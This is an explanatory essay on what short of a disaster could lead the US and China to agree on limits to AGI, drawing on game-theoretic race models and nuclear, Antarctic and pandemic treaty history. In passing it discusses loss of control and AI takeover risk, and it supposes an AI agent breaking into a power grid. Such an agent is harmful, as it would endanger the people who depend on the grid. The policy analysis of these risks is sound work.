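# What Short of a Disaster Could Bring Nations to Agree on AGI

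## What would shared goals on AGI be, and what could bring them about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable systems, and no international agreement limits how they do it. Proposed agreements range from an emergency telephone line to a worldwide ban. People disagree about whether governments would accept any of the stronger proposals before AI has done serious harm, and about whether they should.

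Writers set different thresholds for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts it at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries psychologists give people, which yields a score from 0 to 100 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher threshold, at which AGI would match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The gap between the two is large and would matter in a treaty that mentioned "AGI", since one party could insist that it had not crossed the threshold while the other was sure that it had. Some researchers think AGI already exists. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates of when AGI will arrive have since become much earlier.

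Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly. An AI that can do research can work on building a better AI, which can then do the same, in a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the result could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They also cite sceptics, who argue that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything.

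US officials and researchers mean different things by "super intelligence". In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the administration now prefers "super intelligence". US officials usually use it to mean AI in general, including the chatbots already on sale. Researchers keep the older, stronger sense and mostly write the term as one word. The White House also said that China had agreed to the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), an English bulletin on the same talks from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

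### The race

An AI race is a contest in which each side develops AI faster or less carefully than it would if its rivals held back. Restraint is any deliberate limit on development, from a slower pace to a ban.

The US government talks openly about winning. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government also tries to slow China by restricting exports of the chips that train and run large models. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous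 Chinese models.

China's intentions are less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, part of what Americans call a race is the United States trying to stay ahead of a country that has not decided whether to compete, and an American sprint could lead China to do so.

The race also involves companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries that governments cannot keep pace with these companies, leaving them to race largely unsupervised (Fortune, 2026). Companies also take part in the politics. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

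Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AGI race. As in any arms race, your side could lose or the contest could end in war. People could also lose control of the technology altogether, in which case it would hardly matter who had been ahead. Someone who gives little weight to that last danger will see much less reason for restraint, and may reasonably think the best policy is to win.

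### Four levels of agreement

The least that governments can do is talk and warn one another. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, although Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

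A common prohibition is a promise by each country not to do something. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the 2026 talks, describes that statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Such promises commit the two armies to little if neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine in the first place. They are also easy to make vague, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will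 work.

Verified limits are much harder, because governments would have to give up something they want and let a rival check that they had done so. They might cap the computing power used to train a single model and open their data centres to inspectors. The main purpose of this checking, called verification, is to give early warning of breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement in order to race ahead. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on AI, but there is a precedent in nuclear weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Unlike missiles, AI is not easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and the existing measurements of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong.

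The most ambitious level of agreement is a common view of whether anyone should build superintelligence, who would control it, and what it would be for. The closest that the US and China have come is in general statements at a summit. Xi told Trump at the White House in September 2026 that humans should keep control of AI and that it should serve human progress, and Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Probably no government would object to these statements, but two leaders who accepted all of them could still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence next year. The White House also wants to limit how far talks go. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as writing that dialogue "cannot be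 allowed to drift toward global governance".

Governments can share goals about what to do or avoid next without sharing a vision of the future they ultimately want. Talks, prohibitions and verified limits all serve such goals. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which would carry on as before. Two governments might also share a vision, such as an AI that cures diseases and obeys people, and still race to build it because each believes the other would take less care.

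Governments also do not have to reach the levels in order. The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Lima promise, which committed them to more, was still in place after the dialogue had ended.

### Warnings and policy windows

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the software that controls an electricity grid. If the power fails for a week and many people die, that is a disaster, meaning an event that kills many people or does comparable harm. If engineers lock the agent out before the power fails, it is a near-miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. A warning shot is any event, harmful or not, that makes a larger future danger plain to decision-makers. Both versions of the break-in could be warning shots, and so could a laboratory test in which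 the agent only showed that it could break in. A frightening event is not a warning shot if ministers conclude only that one careless company shipped one bad product, because they have learned nothing about the danger from later products. Catalyst, the broadest term, covers any event, finding, proposal or change of mood that makes cooperation more likely.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential explanation of why alarm sometimes turns into policy but more often fades in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. In the summary by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon pictured policymaking as three separate streams: problems that people notice, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide for a short period, called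 a policy window, and somebody can join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts abruptly to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone has the chance to use them.

The release of ChatGPT shows that a display of AI capability can prompt governments to act without leading them to agree on binding limits. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and within about two months it had 100 million users. It was a warning shot only in the loose sense, since nobody got hurt, but politicians who had thought of AI as a specialist subject could now try it themselves. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks. European legislators amended a draft AI law, in progress since 2021, to cover general-purpose models. The British government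 held an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and several countries founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. But the Bletchley declaration was not binding, and no binding international agreement to limit the most capable systems followed.

Kingdon's scheme fits this rather well. Europe had a text ready to amend, but no draft treaty had the major powers' backing, so attention went to measures that governments could take quickly and mostly by themselves. A treaty also needs policy windows to open in several capitals at once, a difficulty Kingdon didn't need to consider because the book was about policymaking inside the United States. The window in Washington may well have closed by the time the one in Beijing opens.

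### Why people expect a catastrophe

Many people have concluded that only a catastrophe could bring nations to agree on AGI. Russell told NDTV that world leaders would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 explosion at a Soviet nuclear reactor. He also said that the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called such a disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand and nobody can check it, but there are reasons for the pessimism behind it.

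One obstacle is that the danger is abstract. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss the threat as science fiction. They see one advantage in this, which is that a government that thinks the threat is imaginary is less likely to start a war to stop a rival's programme. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their logic seems right, but it gives policymakers little to act on.

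Companies and governments that held back on AI would lose revenue this year, and perhaps their lead. The benefit would be preventing a harm, but nobody could point afterwards to a harm that never happened. The more hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI, the harder it is to stop, even after a clear warning.

The rivals also distrust each other. In what game theorists call an assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint, but only if it trusts the other to keep to it. A government that doubts its rival will race even when it would rather not. Edelman, a participant in the long-running talks between the American think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust one another on these issues.

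Taken literally, though, the belief is already false. The Lima promise, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding all came about without an AI disaster, between governments that distrusted each other the whole time. Mutual interest was enough for talks and for prohibitions. It has not yet produced a verified limit on anything, and that is where the claim that nothing short of a catastrophe will do is still a serious one. Those who hope to prove it wrong put their faith in various other catalysts:

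- A near-miss could frighten governments as a disaster would, without the deaths.
- Scientists could form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a view of a problem's causes and have a hearing in several governments.
- The people who build AI could ask for limits on their own work, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did when they called for "pacing the frontier", in the phrase that ThePrint reported.
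- Voters could make it costly for politicians to do nothing.
- Better verification could let governments check on a rival they do not trust.
- A treaty could come first, and trust could grow from the experience of keeping it.
- Washington and Beijing could start with small practical agreements and build larger ones on top.
- Rivals could come to share a picture of the future in which it matters less who gets there first.

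## What has to change before rivals stop racing?

All of these catalysts would have to influence the same decision, a government's choice between racing and restraint without knowing what its rival will do. A simple two-player model helps show which parts of that decision a catalyst could change. The numbers in the model are illustrative, not estimates.

### Two rivals and a shared risk

Two states each choose to race or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower AI development and get 5 each. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, which is also worth 5 each on average. But if either state races, there is a probability p of a disaster, in which case neither gains anything and both lose 20.

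Your own state's average payoffs look like this:

| Your state | Your rival | Your payoff | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| races | restrains | 10 − 30p | 7 | 1 |
| restrains | races | −20p | −2 | −6 |
| races | races | 5 − 25p | 2.5 | −2.5 |

If your rival shows restraint, racing is the better reply when 10 − 30p > 5, or p < 1/6. If your rival races, racing is the better reply at any p below 1, because the disaster threatens you either way and racing at least gives you a chance of winning.

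If p is below 1/6, you should race whatever your rival does, and so should your rival. At p = 0.1 you both race and get 2.5, though you could both have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. It is named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both kept quiet. Promises don't help, because each side would break its own promise even if it were certain that the other would keep to it.

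Above 1/6 you want to restrain if your rival does. Joint restraint is now stable, in the sense that neither side gains by abandoning it alone, but so is joint racing. This is the assurance game, and your best choice depends on what you expect. Let q be the chance that your rival races. Restraint gives you 5(1 − q) − 20pq on average, and racing gives you (10 − 30p)(1 − q) + (5 − 25p)q. Restraint is at least as good when

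q ≤ (30p − 5)/(25p).

At p = 0.2 the limit is 0.20, so restraint is the better choice only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that your rival will hold back too. At p = 0.3 the limit is 0.53, so restraint is still the better choice even if you think your rival is slightly more likely than not to race. Greater danger makes up for some lack of trust, but not all of it. A government that put the chance of disaster at one half would still race if it were certain that its rival would.

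Published models differ in their details but have a similar turning point. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. AGI gets built either way, so restraint here means going more slowly rather than stopping. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B, and if either has accelerated, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance x of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When it is less than c, joint restraint becomes stable, although joint acceleration remains stable too. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, joint restraint becomes stable once c exceeds 3.

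Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter cheating by threatening to punish it in the next round. That works less well here because AGI arrives only once, and there may be no next round. Abraham and colleagues find that the threat can still hold if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development benefits the rivals more in the meantime than mutual haste. An agreement should therefore be easier to sustain while AGI still looks some way off. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation could become possible once Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

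### What a catalyst could change

In these models, leaders' choices depend on how likely they believe a disaster is and how bad they believe it would be. In the illustration, a lone winner gains 5 more than it would by sharing, and a disaster leaves it 25 worse off than sharing. Restraint is therefore stable when leaders believe the chance of disaster is above 5/(5 + 25), or 1/6. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses the same calculation with other values. It finds that a 10 per cent risk is enough to make restraint stable if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and that 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

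The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks the risk would have to be well over 50 per cent. That would be right only for leaders who think winning is even better than disaster is bad. Such leaders may exist. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could see delay as a death sentence. A risk that sounds alarming may still be too small to stop the race. According to the post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more for an AI takeover. With the payoffs in the illustration, a head of government who put the risk at exactly 10 per cent would go on racing.

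A catalyst could also change what the sides gain by sharing. If joint restraint were worth 7 to each side instead of 5, perhaps because they pooled their medical research, the threshold would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. Dividing the winner's prize would be even more effective. Suppose a lone winner kept 7 and gave 3 to the other side. At p = 0.2, a government could then tolerate a 0.68 chance of its rival racing, up from 0.20, because a cheater would gain less and the other side would lose less. But a state would have to promise this before the race and keep its promise after winning, when nobody might be able to force it to.

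Domestic politics also affects the threshold. If restraint took 1 point off a leader's payoff through lost revenue and accusations of weakness, the threshold would rise to 1/5. If angry voters took 1 point off the payoff of a leader who raced, it would fall to about 0.13. With a penalty of 5 for racing, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. A treaty with severe and certain sanctions would have the same effect.

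None of this works if only one government changes its mind. Suppose Washington puts p at 0.3 and Beijing puts it at 0.1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If Washington knows that, it will race too, because its payoff is −2.5 if it races and −6 if it holds back.

Two governments can race even when both are alarmed. Suppose both put p at 0.3, but each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other puts it at 0.1 and will race. Since 60 per cent is above the limit of 53, both race, although each would have held back if it had known what the other believed. Each side has to be alarmed, know that the other is alarmed, and know that the other knows it, which game theorists call common knowledge. A secret intelligence report could therefore convince both governments and still leave them racing, whereas a joint public statement of the same facts might make restraint much more likely.

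The governments also need common knowledge of a plan. "Restraint" could mean a cap on computing power, a ban on AI that improves itself or a promise to test models for longer, and a state that keeps to one of these may appear to be cheating if its rival expected another. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even when both countries fear AGI enough to cooperate, they will do so only if they can share information and verify each other's commitments.

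### The security dilemma

Governments that only want to be safe often expect the worst of each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that this happens because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened any country with a coast or colonies. This security dilemma can produce an arms race between states that would both have been happy with things as they were.

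Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau with the structure of an assurance game. The hunters all eat well if everyone stays to trap the stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis thought international politics was harder than the hunt, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors. A rival may sincerely prefer restraint this year and have a different government in four years.

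Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. The model supports this. If the state left behind lost 10 instead of getting 0, the threshold would stay at 1/6, but at p = 0.2 a government could tolerate only an 11 per cent chance that its rival would race, down from 20 per cent.

A state that could survive a rival breaking an agreement has time to wait and see whether it does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The argument about AGI is much the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays made the best-known case for an American race, wrote that a country a few months behind could be "permanently left behind". If he is right, hardly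 any level of trust between rivals will be enough to stop them racing.

Jervis suggested several remedies for the security dilemma. Inspections give warning of a breach, and a large bargain can be easier to keep if it is split into small ones, since neither side loses much if the other cheats on one. A state can even gain by making its rival harder to hurt. Around 1960 some American analysts hoped that the Soviets would harden their missile sites, because a rival that could survive a first strike would be less nervous. Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction difficult, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether the model inside is designing drugs or planning cyberattacks.

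Bad reasoning can make all this worse. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. People who say America must race because China might are in danger of leaving out the same possibility.

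Governments also tend to assume that everyone can see they mean no harm. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. By that logic, a Chinese protest against American chip controls is evidence of Chinese ambitions. The opposite mistake can do just as much harm. Britain in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom it could reassure, and Jervis thought this policy "helped destroy Europe".

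### Racing to the precipice

The two-player model treats the risk of disaster as fixed, but the risk depends on how careful the racers are, which their rivalry affects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each competitor gives up to win.

Each of n teams has an ability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters a lot and cutting safety gains little.

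Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and that win is now more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting corners where the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n. This gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety once μ is as large as en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the risk disappears.

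Surprisingly, knowing more about ability can make the race more dangerous. In the model, the risk for the two hostile teams rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each knows its own ability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. The risk is also 67 per cent if everyone knows everyone's ability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. At half the enmity, the risk is zero when teams know nothing about ability, 56 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because more competitors make it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

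In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to their model's case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now compare their AI systems on public benchmarks, which puts them closer to the most informed case. That ignorance probably can't be restored, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy would also undermine the trust an agreement needs. Reducing enmity looks more promising because it lowers the risk in every version of the model, and they suggest doing so through joint projects and common aims. The model leaves out bargaining and inspection, so it cannot show whether informed rivals could use what they know to police an agreement.

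### Is racing rational?

Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but argues for racing. He wrote that the United States should build a lead so that it can use part of it for safety at the critical moment. He thought a treaty would be unstable because breakout would be too easy and too tempting. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on many things going right. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation with tolerable losses. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

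Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's own interest, even that of the likely winner. They begin with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revise them in three steps:

| | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
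| After doubting the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the ranking of the numbers matters. The numbers cover dangers beyond losing control of AI, including misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, and disruption that comes faster than societies can adapt. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

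They doubt that winning the race would bring dominance, because a lead may not last. A rival can steal a model or copy much of what it does, and a country that feared permanent defeat could sabotage the leader's data centres. Dominance might also require a very large lead.

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma in the second row, which counts the dangers of a mutual race. Doubts about the prize make the payoffs for racing alone and joint restraint equal. The game becomes an assurance game only when the gains from cooperation are added. That step is the easiest to challenge, because governments have yet to show that they can obtain those gains. But the table may understate the case against racing, since it does not reduce the payoff for racing alone to account for accidents, although a lone racer could have one. In the worked model, that risk by itself ends the prisoner's dilemma once p exceeds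 1/6.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. In the model, this means q depends partly on a country's own behaviour. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They point out that in 2025 researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download, which would be odd in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that q was well below 1, but weaker evidence about what either government would do if it believed that superintelligence was a year away.

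*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument for going faster. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from one crisis to another under similar uncertainty. A faster race would shorten that period. AGI could then help to keep the peace by forecasting the outcome of a blockade or sanctions, so that rivals would have similar expectations and misread each other less often.

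In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed itself is the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but thinks competition does too.

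Kreps and the critics of racing disagree about whether a fast race can also be an open one. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to follow each other's progress through published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage secrecy and sacrifice safety for speed. If Kreps is right, a shorter race could mean fewer chances for a war by mistake. But if racing does encourage secrecy, governments would be rushing ahead with even less knowledge of each other's progress.

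The critics have the stronger case. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage, so states face a prisoner's dilemma over openness within the larger one over speed. Openness would not remove the danger of accidents either. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts corners when it can see a rival close behind, so the information that prevents a war might help to cause an accident. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many researchers now expect, the murky period will be short anyway and there is less to gain by hurrying.

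## Is a disaster necessary, and would one be enough?

Stuart Russell's prediction that leaders will act on AI only after another Chernobyl contains two claims. The first is that governments will not agree to limit a dangerous technology until it has done terrible harm, and the second is that they will agree once it has. People tend to take the second for granted. There is some historical evidence on both, because governments have signed treaties without a disaster to prompt them and have also failed to reach agreement after disasters occurred.

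| | Agreement | Little agreement, or a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Chernobyl (1986) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki (1945), Fukushima (2011), COVID-19 (from 2020) |
| No disaster | Antarctic Treaty (1959), Outer Space Treaty (1967), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Three Mile Island (1979), autonomous weapons (up to 2026) |

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet about it. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted to an accident only after Swedish officials pressed it. Fallout spread across Europe, as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two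 binding conventions. One requires countries to promptly warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries request and give help after an accident.

Five months is extraordinarily fast. Governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The speed was largely due to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that had existed since 1957. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to settle whether Moscow would come to a conference called by the West. The agency also employed nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. No other organisation was as well placed. Any permanent member could veto action in the UN Security Council, and the OECD, the club of rich market economies, did not include the Soviet Union.

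The agency's experts also had voluntary guidelines to work from, written after an earlier accident. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, though about 140,000 people fled. The United States could fix the faults by itself, and no treaty followed. But in the next few years the IAEA wrote the guidelines, which covered warning and assistance, and its lawyers could turn them into conventions in 1986. The American nuclear industry also set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl.

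The 1986 agreements were modest, however. Neither convention limited reactors or sent in inspectors, and countries could choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A binding convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. The 1986 conventions reached the level of talking and warning. The United States and China reached that level on AI in September 2026 without a disaster, although only between themselves. A verified cap on computing power after an AI disaster would go far beyond what governments agreed to after Chernobyl.

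### Disasters that did not lead to a treaty

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The accident got the top rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. The IAEA could have drafted a new treaty, as it had after Chernobyl, but its members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require safer designs. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 governments adopted a declaration instead. Most of the harm had stayed inside Japan, and governments already had a duty to warn neighbours.

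In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began. Neither side gave way, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949.

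The Baruch Plan interests people who work on AI because it was very ambitious and governments still discussed it for a while. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when proposals that would normally have seemed naive got a serious hearing. They attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

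The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it "too simple" to think that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed they could not stop it, and governments took more than a decade to set up the IAEA. Fear was only one of their motives. President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order.

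Unlike a reactor accident, Hiroshima also showed how powerful the weapon was. In the model of two rivals, if a disaster convinces leaders that winning alone is worth 15 instead of 10, the risk at which joint restraint becomes stable rises from 1/6 to 2/7. A government whose estimate of the danger rose from 10 to 25 per cent would then still race, although 25 per cent would have been more than enough for stable restraint at the old value. An AI disaster could easily have the same effect. If an AI agent blacked out several countries, governments would learn that such agents are dangerous, but also that they are useful as weapons.

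COVID-19 was not a weapon, did enormous harm in almost every country, and struck when the World Health Organization (WHO) was over 70 years old. Earlier outbreaks had also given warning. Governments strengthened the existing health regulations after SARS in 2003, but Ebola in 2014 led mostly to calls for better preparation. In December 2021, WHO's members decided to write a pandemic treaty. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to be legally binding, on 20 May 2025. The United States did not take part.

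The agreement has still not taken effect, because it lacks an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Governments have been negotiating the annex since July 2025. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments insist on equal weight for access to pathogens and a share of the benefits. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a contract on sharing benefits before using them. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 assembly as the new target for finishing the annex. That will be more than seven years after the pandemic began, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement.

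These governments could not agree on how to divide the benefits, even though they had all been through the same disaster and were mostly not military rivals. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm an AI race by promising to share the gains, which makes restraint much easier in the model.

### Treaties that no disaster prompted

During the Cold War, rival nations agreed to verified limits on their activities in Antarctica without a catastrophe first. In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ran research stations there during an international scientific programme in 1957 and 1958, and the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December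 1959. The treaty set the territorial claims aside without settling them, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and allowed each of the twelve to send observers to any station at any time.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from putting nuclear weapons into orbit or claiming the Moon as territory. Countries agreed to it two years before the first Moon landing. They had some reasons for alarm, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and an American nuclear test in space that summer that damaged several satellites, but neither was a disaster. The treaty does not provide for inspections of objects in orbit. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, which American officials decided was within the rules.

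Lasers that blind soldiers were close to deployment by the mid-1990s. The Red Cross and other campaigners argued that permanently blinding soldiers was cruel and had little military purpose, and in 1995 the Pentagon gave up weapons designed to do it. A few weeks later governments banned them in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had used them on a large scale. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

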